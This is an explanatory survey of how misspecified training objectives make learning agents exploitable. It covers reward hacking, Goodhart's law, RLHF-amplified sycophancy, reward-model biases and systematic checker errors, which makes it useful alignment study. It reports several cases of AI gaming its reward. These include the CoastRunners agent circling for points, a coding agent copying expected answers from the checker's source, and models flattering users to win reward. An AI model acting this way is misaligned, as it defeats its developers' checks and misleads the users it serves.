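# How learning agents with misspecified objectives are exploited by adversarial counterparts

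## The agent, its training objective and a counterpart that adapts

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. When that reward differs from what the agent's owner wants, the agent repeats certain mistakes, and another party can learn them and profit from them. Suppose a shop trains a sales agent on profit plus customer ratings. The agent finds that a customer who complains leaves a poor rating unless the price comes down, so it gives a discount whenever someone complains. A buyer who would have paid full price notices this and gets a discount on every visit by complaining, even though the agent handles each complaint correctly according to its own reward.

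### Objectives and policies

The *true objective* is what the owner wants, written as a payoff function, which here is profit. The *training objective* is the reward that the agent learns to maximise, which here is profit plus a bonus for good ratings. In many systems the training objective is the output of a *reward model*, a network trained on human or machine judgements to score the agent's work. The reward model has biases of its own. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Discount if the customer complains, otherwise hold the price" is a policy.

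The two objectives can differ without causing harm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$ for an output $y$ in a situation $x$, and the reward used in training as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$. It calls the reward misspecified when $\tilde{r}$ does not rank the outputs in the same order as $r^*$. Adding ten points to every outcome would change all the numbers but not the ranking. The ratings bonus, however, can change the ranking. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an item costs the shop 60 and sells for 100, or for 80 after a discount. The buyer would pay up to 110, and each star in the rating adds 10 to the agent's reward.

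| Customer | Agent's choice | Profit (true objective) | Stars | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays quiet | Full price | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| Stays quiet | Discount | 20 | 5 | 70 |
| Complains | Full price | 40 | 1 | 50 |
| Complains | Discount | 20 | 5 | 70 |

The *objective error* is the difference between the last column and the profit column. It appears in all four rows, but it reverses the ranking only when the customer complains. The error is also *systematic*. Each complaint pushes the agent in the same direction, so the error does not average out, even over a thousand sales.

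Real selling agents can have simpler rewards than this one. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a language model learns to sell by negotiating contracts of seven to ten terms with another language model. It earns its own normalised utility if a deal closes and a fixed penalty if none does, minus small deductions for malformed messages and for prolonging the talks. Whether that reward is misspecified depends on the owner's preferences. An owner with other buyers waiting might well prefer no deal to a poor one, but a large enough penalty would train the agent to favour the poor deal. The study's buyer is not a *counterpart* in the sense used here, which means a party that adapts to the agent for its own gain. The buyer is frozen and has no reward of its own, so it cannot learn to exploit the seller.

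### Terms from game theory

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player wins the other loses. A single table of numbers $A$ describes such a game. When the first player picks row $i$ and the second picks column $j$, the first receives $A_{ij}$ and the second receives $-A_{ij}$. Rock-paper-scissors for a stake of one is an example. In a *general-sum game*, each player has a separate payoff table, so both can gain or both can lose. Most bargaining is general-sum. The shop and its buyer have opposed interests over the price, but both lose if the sale falls through. The contracts just described also include terms on which each side has its own preferred level. Each side can concede on the terms it cares less about, which negotiators call logrolling.

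A player's *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always throws rock, and complaining is the best response to the shop's agent.

The *minimax value* of a zero-sum game is the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero, and a player secures it by throwing each hand a third of the time. *Exploitability* is how far a policy falls below the minimax value when it meets a best response. In the notation of *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), a paper on computing solutions to such games, the exploitability of a mixed strategy $x$ for the first player is

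$$v^* - \min x^{\mathsf{T}}A,$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game and the minimum runs over the opponent's choices. Take a player who throws rock half the time and the other two hands a quarter each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player loses 0.25 a round on average, and that is the exploitability. For a player who always throws rock it is 1.

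Outside zero-sum games the measure needs changing, because an opponent who best-responds maximizes its own payoff and may not be hurting anyone. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages the amount each player could gain by switching to a best response. This average is zero only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player gains by switching alone. It is a good test of whether a whole set of strategies is stable, but it does not isolate one owner's loss, which has to be measured directly against the true objective.

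The *Stackelberg value* is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first and letting the other best-respond. If the shop could post a price of 110 and convince everyone that it never bargains, the buyer would pay it and the shop would make 50. (At exactly 110 the buyer is indifferent. The definition in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) settles such ties in favour of the player who commits.)

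Commitment matters because a learner will often come round to it. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes that a player who repeats its Stackelberg strategy every round against a low-regret learner can, under mild conditions, count on roughly its Stackelberg value per round. Regret here is a shortfall. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it as the average gap per round between the best single action and the learner's own choices. Over $T$ rounds that is

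$$\frac{\max_a R(a) - R_{\text{learner}}}{T},$$

where $R(a)$ is the total payoff from taking action $a$ in every round and $R_{\text{learner}}$ is the total that the learner in fact earned. A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, so that it does about as well as the best single action in hindsight. The payoffs in the formula are the learner's own, which for a trained agent means the training objective. The shop's agent could have no regret at all about profit plus stars and still lose the shop 20 on every complaint.

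### Two senses of "exploit"

The word "exploit" has two uses in this literature that are easy to confuse. An agent can exploit a flaw in its own objective, or a counterpart can exploit the agent. The older standard example is of the first kind and involves no counterpart. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught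 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

In the first sense of *exploitation*, more clearly called *reward hacking*, the agent exploits its reward by raising it at the expense of the true objective, and no other party gains. In the second sense, a counterpart gains by adapting to the agent's regularities, while the agent's owner loses on the true objective.

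The word "adversarial" causes the same trouble. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses it for a coding agent that reads the source of the program checking its work and copies out the expected answers. In both papers the agent is the adversary and its developer is the victim, so a reader who expects a hostile third party will misread them.

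Still, the first kind of exploitation can open the way to the second. Reward hacking can leave an agent with a policy that others can reliably trigger, as when the boat goes wherever targets keep reappearing. If a rival team could place targets, it could draw the boat out of the race by putting three in a side channel. The rival would only need to see the boat turn towards targets, and could do this without changing the agent's code or knowing how it learned. Complaints could be used to steer the shop's agent in the same way. In the real boat race, nobody could move the targets or stood to gain from it, so no rival exploited the hack. The second kind of exploitation can also occur without the first. A rock-paper-scissors player who always throws rock loses to anyone who notices, though it may have hacked nothing.

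### From Goodhart's law to failures between several parties

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later argued in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. In the regressional form, picking the highest scorers also picks the luckiest. In the extremal form, extreme scores come from unusual circumstances in which the old correlation fails. In the causal form, pushing up a score may leave the thing it used to indicate unchanged. Only the *adversarial* form involves a second party, since choosing by a proxy gives other people a reason to make their own aims coincide with it. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height.

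Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave the adversarial form a small model, which they named after Campbell's law, a related observation about social statistics. One party, the regulator, wants $G_R$ but can select only on a metric $M_R$ that contains something extra. The other party wants $G_A$ and picks its own metric after seeing the regulator's:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

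Suppose $X$ is positive as often as negative. Over all possible states, raising $M_A$ does not raise $G_A$ on average. But the regulator keeps only the states where $M_R$ is high, and in those $X$ is mostly positive, so a high $M_A$ goes with a high $G_A$. The regulator's selection therefore gives the other party what it wants. (The paper claims that $M_A$ and $G_A$ are uncorrelated over all states for a normally distributed $X$ with any mean, but if $X$ is independent of $G_A$, the mean has to be zero.) In the shop, $G_R$ is profit and $X$ is the ratings bonus.

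Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from "cobra effects", in which the other party's motive comes from an incentive the regulator created. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which came out in a journal in 2019, extended the idea to several interacting systems. He lists five classes of failure. Accidental steering and coordination failure need no ill will from anyone. The remaining classes do involve an opponent:

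- *Adversarial optimisation*: the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system, and the opponent seeks out the cases that the victim's model handles badly or that serve the opponent's own goal. A chess engine that learns which openings its rival plays worst is an example.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: the opponent feeds false evidence into the data from which the victim learns, or hides true evidence. False reviews on a rating site are spoofing. Discouraging the least satisfied customers from leaving reviews is filtering.
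- *Goal co-option*: the opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on, and changes it. Someone with access to the stored training labels can flip a few of them and badly damage the classifier that learns from them.

Similar conduct can fall into different categories in Manheim's scheme. In financial markets, a trader who makes real trades to lure others into moving the price is doing adversarial optimisation, while one who posts orders only to cancel them is spoofing, because the orders are false evidence.

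One variant of adversarial optimisation, which Manheim calls "optimization theft", applies directly to the shop. An attacker finds a quirk in the victim's goal function and uses it to make the victim work for the attacker's goal. The formula is a slightly adapted version of the Campbell's-law model. Both senses of "exploit" apply here, because an opponent can use the same quirk that lets an agent hack its reward. In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim had classified such quirks under goal co-option. The later placement under adversarial optimisation seems right, because a buyer who complains has altered nothing in the shop's system.

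Manheim's paper offers toy models and illustrations but no experiments, and some of its market examples rest on allegations. It sorts failures mainly by what the opponent does, which leaves open why the victim was vulnerable. Its category of adversarial optimisation includes both the chess engine, which may have the right objective but a few weak openings, and the shop's agent, which has the wrong objective. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, had already described his adversarial category as extremely broad compared with the others.

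### Three questions to ask of a reported case

To check whether the objective was wrong, one can score the harmful behaviour on both the training objective and the true one. If it does well on the training objective and badly on the true one, as the discount for complainers does, the objective is at fault. A stricter test is to retrain the agent with a corrected reward and everything else unchanged, and see whether the counterpart's gain disappears.

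An agent can be exploited because its policy is predictable, even if its objective is correct. A rock-paper-scissors player who always throws rock may have trained on the right goal, winning rounds, but against opponents who threw scissors too often. *Modular Discovery* warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but remain exploitable themselves. Correcting the reward would not help such a player, who needs to mix its throws instead. Predictability is not a fault in itself, since a shop with a firm posted price is completely predictable and benefits from it.

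An agent may lose simply because it is less capable than its counterpart. A weak chess engine loses to a strong one even if it has the right objective and varies its play. An agent that breaks down on unfamiliar inputs also lacks capability. Researchers can test for this by giving the agent more computing time or a larger model, with the same reward, and seeing whether it still loses.

Sometimes the answer to all three questions is no. Even an agent that maximises profit perfectly would give the discount to a buyer who really will walk away from any price above 80, because a profit of 20 is better than none. The buyer gets the discount through bargaining power, without any mistake by the agent.

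*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested several buyer models against a seller playing a desperate, begging character. On the deals that closed, GPT-5.4 kept 0.42 of the surplus available to the two sides, while a 30-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to bargain kept 0.70. The trained model closed fewer deals, 77 percent against 89, but it still kept more on average when failed deals are counted as zero, about 0.54 against 0.37. The seller followed a fixed persona and did not adapt, so the result is better evidence of a weakness that a counterpart could exploit than of exploitation itself. Low general capability probably does not explain GPT-5.4's result. Its training may have rewarded accommodating people, in which case the objective is at fault, or it may have had little practice at haggling. The comparison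 cannot separate these explanations, because the smaller model received both a bargaining reward and practice. An experiment could separate them by giving two copies of one model the same amount of negotiating practice, with one rewarded for surplus alone and the other for surplus plus the seller's goodwill.

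## Why errors in a training objective are systematic

Errors in training objectives tend to be systematic, like the shop's ratings bonus, which favours the discount at every complaint. The people who judge or design a reward share leanings and blind spots, training turns their judgements into a fixed function, and optimisation then moves the agent towards whatever that function overrates. Purely random errors would be of little use to a counterpart. If noise in the scoring made the shop's agent give a discount now and then, no buyer could tell when to ask for one.

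### Shared causes

Averaging over many raters removes errors only if the errors are independent. Suppose that $n$ raters score an answer, that each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average score then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Hiring more raters shrinks the second term but does not change the first. Machine judges have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and reports that nine leading language models, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, $\rho$ would be about 0.44, and an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent ones.

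Human raters share a preference for answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer two explanations in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A rater may pick the answer that feels more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception as the user and think the agreeing answer is correct. They conjecture, but have not tested, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Length and confidence can also mislead raters. Longer answers are often more complete, and confident answers are more often right, so a rater in a hurry may treat length and confidence as signs of quality.

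Raters also share blind spots. A rater who reviews the shop's sales transcripts can see that a customer left happy, but not whether the customer would have paid full price, so every needless discount looks like good service. Programs that check an agent's work have blind spots too. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

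Designers leave things out of the rewards they write. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but writes a reward that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so an agent that optimises the written reward hard enough takes resources away from the missing attributes until they reach their lowest possible level. For example, if the shop's reward ignored delivery costs, the agent would offer free express delivery to please customers. The error would have the same sign on every order, because free delivery never saves the shop money.

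### How noise becomes fixed

Some errors do start out as noise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way of building a reward model for a language model. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback is commonly shortened to RLHF.) People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the picks into scores. It assumes that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ on prompt $x$ with probability

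$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training finds the scores $r$ that make the observed picks most likely. The developer then trains the agent to maximise $r$.

If ten raters choose at random between two equally good answers, there is about a one-in-three chance that one answer gets seven or more votes. If it gets exactly seven, the best-fitting difference in score is $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85. Asking more raters would soon have shrunk this difference toward zero, but the finished reward model gives that answer the same 0.85 advantage every time it comes up.

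An error in a reward model can also spread to answers that no rater saw. The model usually computes its score from a long list of numbers that describe the prompt and answer, 4,096 of them in some medium-sized models, each multiplied by a learned weight. An error in one weight affects every answer that has the corresponding feature. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The preferred answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the reward model cannot learn from this comparison alone which of these differences led to the rater's choice.

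More data reduces random errors but does not correct a bias that most raters share, because additional comparisons only make the estimate of that bias more precise.

### Selection favours what the reward overrates

Optimisation adds a bias even when the errors average zero. Suppose that several options are equally good and that each option's score contains an error drawn from a standard normal distribution. An option picked at random is as likely to be overrated as underrated, but the highest scorer is overrated by 1.54 on average if there are 10 options, and by 2.51 if there are 100. Decision theorists call this the *optimiser's curse*, and it is an example of Garrabrant's regressional form of Goodhart's law.

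Real differences in quality weaken the curse but don't remove it. If the quality of the 100 options also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is about 3.55 above average, with half of that coming from real quality and half from error.

A fixed reward model makes the same errors each time it scores the same options, so it ranks the same overrated option first and a counterpart can predict the choice. If the errors were drawn at random for each choice, the overrated option would keep changing unpredictably.

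Training a language model rarely amounts to picking one winner outright. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the old policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The agent maximises its average reward minus $\tau$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right),$$

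where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. So the new policy is proportional to the old policy times $\exp(r/\tau)$, and a small $\tau$ means a weak penalty and strong optimisation.

The exponential can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a language model flatters the user in 1 percent of its answers, and the reward model scores flattering answers 0.5 too high but otherwise rates all answers the same. With $\tau = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{5}$, or about 148. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 148:99, so flattery appears in about 60 percent of answers.

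| $\tau$ | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The bias is 0.5 in every row, so an audit of the reward model alone would give a poor idea of how often the trained agent will flatter.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues use this formula to work out when training makes a language model more *sycophantic*, by which they mean more inclined to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed. They write $\beta$ where the formula above has $1/\tau$, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that does not. Their first theorem gives the change in its average as

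$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{old}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big].$$

By the formula for the new policy, the new average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the old average leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ under the old policy, divided by $Z$. Agreement therefore rises exactly when, among the old policy's answers, those that agree tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$.

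If the old policy agrees with probability $p$, the change can also be written as

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. In the flattery example $p$ is 0.01, $m_1$ is about 148 and $m_0$ is 1, which gives the same rise of 59 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues observe that the factor $p(1-p)$ nearly vanishes when the old policy is sure of its answer, and conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. The example shows that this depends on how strong the optimisation is, because a probability of 1 percent was no protection against a factor of 148.

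Under weak optimisation, only average scores matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise agreement even if correcting answers score higher on average. The same holds for *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model generates $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

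The paper then traces the difference in reward back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring them to correcting answers is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. The first nine pairs contribute log-odds of about 0.41 each, or 3.65 in all, but the tenth contributes −4.60, so the reward model gives correcting answers the higher average score.

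Raters can favour responses that agree with the user, whichever side of an issue the user takes. A developer will therefore not remove this bias by balancing the training data between opposing opinions.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and either added a hint of the user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest.

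The direction of the bias predicted the direction of the change. On most prompts, though, the reward was higher for correction, and optimisation made the model more truthful on those prompts. The theory also assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, which no real training run has.

### Biases measured in reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement with the user alongside four other features that language models overuse: length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. A simple correlation between a feature and the reward would not isolate that feature's effect, since long answers, for example, are often more detailed too. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels out the effects of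 rewriting itself. For each feature, they used 100 questions and collected three human votes on every pair.

The study tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset, and three commercial language models acting as judges. The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60 percent of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with human choices but at +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

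A reward model's strong preference is not always an error. The reward models preferred lists to prose 89.5 percent of the time, the most lopsided result, but people also liked lists, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15 percent of cases. The reward models favored agreement no more than people did. If the true objective is what people choose, that leaves little excess agreement to explain, but if it is accurate information, the raters themselves are a source of the error. The commercial judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for human raters.

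Some of these biases seem to come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they favoured it only slightly, choosing it 54.4 percent of the time, yet jargon was one of the features on which the trained reward models differed most from human judgement. The study covers only single questions in English. The human majority is also somewhat noisy because each pair received only three votes, so part of the disagreement may come from inconsistency among the raters.

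In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. They used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, added the user's answer to the prompt, right in some cases and wrong in others, and recorded how often the model favored that answer.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
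|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Each model had picked the right answer when the user offered no opinion, so ignorance cannot explain the first column. The researchers also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and the models' accuracy in preferring them to wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 percent. An agent that honestly expresses doubt therefore receives less reward even when its answer is correct. The order of the answer options also mattered, with deviations of 2 to 28 percent.

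Length bias can run in opposite directions in different models. One test used short and long versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. The older model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to stop them rewarding length, penalised it instead and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Each model's error is systematic, but a counterpart has to learn the biases of the particular agent it faces, because padding answers helps with the older model and hurts with these newer ones.

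### Random errors and learnable errors

If systematic errors matter more than random ones, an agent should learn despite a reward that is often wrong at random, but fail when the errors follow a pattern. Experimenters can test this in training with *verifiable rewards*, where a program or another model checks each answer, by adding errors of any kind to the checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic when it also depends on another feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

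Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If both are random, the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

When both error rates are 40 percent, right answers are rewarded 60 percent of the time and wrong answers 40 percent. $J$ is only 0.2, but right answers are still rewarded more often, so the agent should learn in the right direction, though more slowly.

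Experiments largely support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, against 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues instead made the errors follow a pattern. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for training without these errors. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because it did not increase the reward enough for the agent to learn it.

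Random errors can sometimes do serious damage, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30 percent of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. Limited training time and a KL penalty can also leave the final accuracy lower. At the same $J$, accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones.

Even rewards that carry no information can raise a model's score. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain vanished on newer competition problems. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies behaviors the model already had, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the test problems were in the model's earlier training data. Given the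 first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8 percent. Others attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. But random rewards cannot have taught the model which answers were right, so these results do not show that errors in a reward are harmless.

The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

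### Errors that many situations share

A checker that accepts a wrong answer gives it the same reward as the right one, so the formula for the optimal policy multiplies both answers' probabilities by the same factor, $\exp(r/\tau)$. Training should then make accepted answers more common without changing the proportion of wrong ones among them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) investigated why actual training departs from this prediction.

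Researchers trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct product and one wrong number for each problem. They kept the number of checker errors constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong number. Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong number, training reduced this to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems shared one, the average rose to 16 percent, though the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent and the median fell slightly. At a higher learning rate the rise was clear, at 60 percentage points.

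This happens because all the problems share one set of weights. Training on a problem that accepts the wrong number raises that number's probability on every problem, and training on one that rejects it lowers the probability. If only one problem has the error, the other 63 counteract it, but nothing counteracts an error common to all of them. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error made no difference.

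They also repaired the checker in two ways that removed equal numbers of errors. Removing the shared wrong number led to an accuracy of 98.7 percent after training, and removing the scattered ones to 90.9 percent. At the higher learning rate the gap was 38 points. A count of errors would have rated the two repairs equal. (Policies with separate parameters for each problem also showed a gap, of 6 points, so sharing does not account for all of it.)

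The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its training data. Li and colleagues offer their mechanism as a hypothesis about larger models, and nobody has tested that hypothesis yet. It would fit the results above, since a word like "python" can appear in an answer to any question, while flipped rewards on scattered questions push the agent in conflicting directions.

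### Errors that do no harm

Even a large and persistent error may have no effect, or may help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of error that generally do no harm in policy-gradient training, where each step raises the probability of answers that score above the agent's current average. If the reward model misjudges an answer but still scores it below that average, the agent will usually avoid it anyway, and avoiding it matters only if it was the best answer. An error on an answer the agent almost never gives also has little effect, because each answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability.

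The helpful errors are those that underrate mediocre answers. Suppose that the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the agent starts out far more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. With a perfectly accurate reward, the mediocre answer gains probability first, because it is common and its reward is above average. Soon the agent gives almost nothing else, and learning stalls. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the agent avoids this stall and learns the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

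Another experiment trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both.

The theorem assumes a simple linear policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. The researchers then designed a measure of reward-model accuracy that excludes errors that are harmless under their theory. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. It is therefore still hard to tell from a list of a reward model's errors which ones will matter.

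### Which errors count as systematic

An error is systematic if it depends on a feature of the situation or the behaviour and has the same sign whenever that feature recurs. Examples are the ratings bonus and a reward model's tendency to score agreement or confident wording higher. An error drawn afresh at each judgement is not systematic, even if it is large enough to slow learning or lower the final accuracy. A chance mistake becomes systematic once training has fixed it in a reward model, but it affects few answers unless others share the feature responsible for it. A systematic error is harmless if it leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, because it then never changes a decision.

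These judgements also depend on who chooses the situation. An agent in training can choose its answers but not the questions, so it cannot exploit a checker that fails only on certain questions. A counterpart can often choose or at least influence the question, and so can make a rare error frequent.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws this distinction between occasional errors and errors that an adversary chooses, using the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program for testing whether a number is prime is wrong about one number in 10,000, always the same ones. Someone who uses it to count the primes below a million will meet about 100 errors, and since there are 78,498 such primes, the count will be off by at most about 0.13 percent. Now suppose another person chooses the numbers and gains whenever the program accepts one that is not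 prime. That person needs only one such number and can submit it every time. The program is then wrong about every number it receives, although its error rate over all numbers has not changed. Similarly, if few ordinary customers complain, a trial on ordinary sales will show that the ratings bonus costs the shop almost nothing, but this will stop being true once a buyer learns to complain on every visit.

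## How a wrong objective becomes an exploitable policy

A counterpart profits from an agent's actions, so the damage from an error in the training objective depends on how training turns payoffs into a policy. In a simple example, a guard protects two sites, worth 4 and 6, but can cover only one each night. A thief attacks one site each night. If the guard is at the other site, the thief gains the value of the attacked site and the owner loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

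### The guard's mistake and the thief's gain

Let $p$ be the probability that the guard covers site 1. An attack on site 1 then costs the owner $4(1-p)$ on average, and an attack on site 2 costs $6p$. A thief who knows $p$ picks whichever is larger, so the guard does best by making them equal:

$$4(1-p) = 6p, \qquad p = 0.4.$$

Either attack now causes a loss of 2.4, and no other $p$ guarantees a smaller loss, so this is the minimax policy. For sites worth $a$ and $b$, the same step gives $p = a/(a+b)$.

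Suppose the designer swaps the two values by mistake, so that the training objective puts 6 on site 1 and 4 on site 2. The guard learns to cover site 1 with probability 0.6. By its training objective, it loses 2.4 whichever site the thief attacks, so its training results look perfect. Under the true values, the owner loses 1.6 from an attack on site 1 and 3.6 from an attack on site 2. If the thief picks at random, the owner loses 2.6 a night, only slightly more than before. If the thief learns to attack site 2 every night, the owner loses 3.6 a night, so the guard's exploitability is 1.2.

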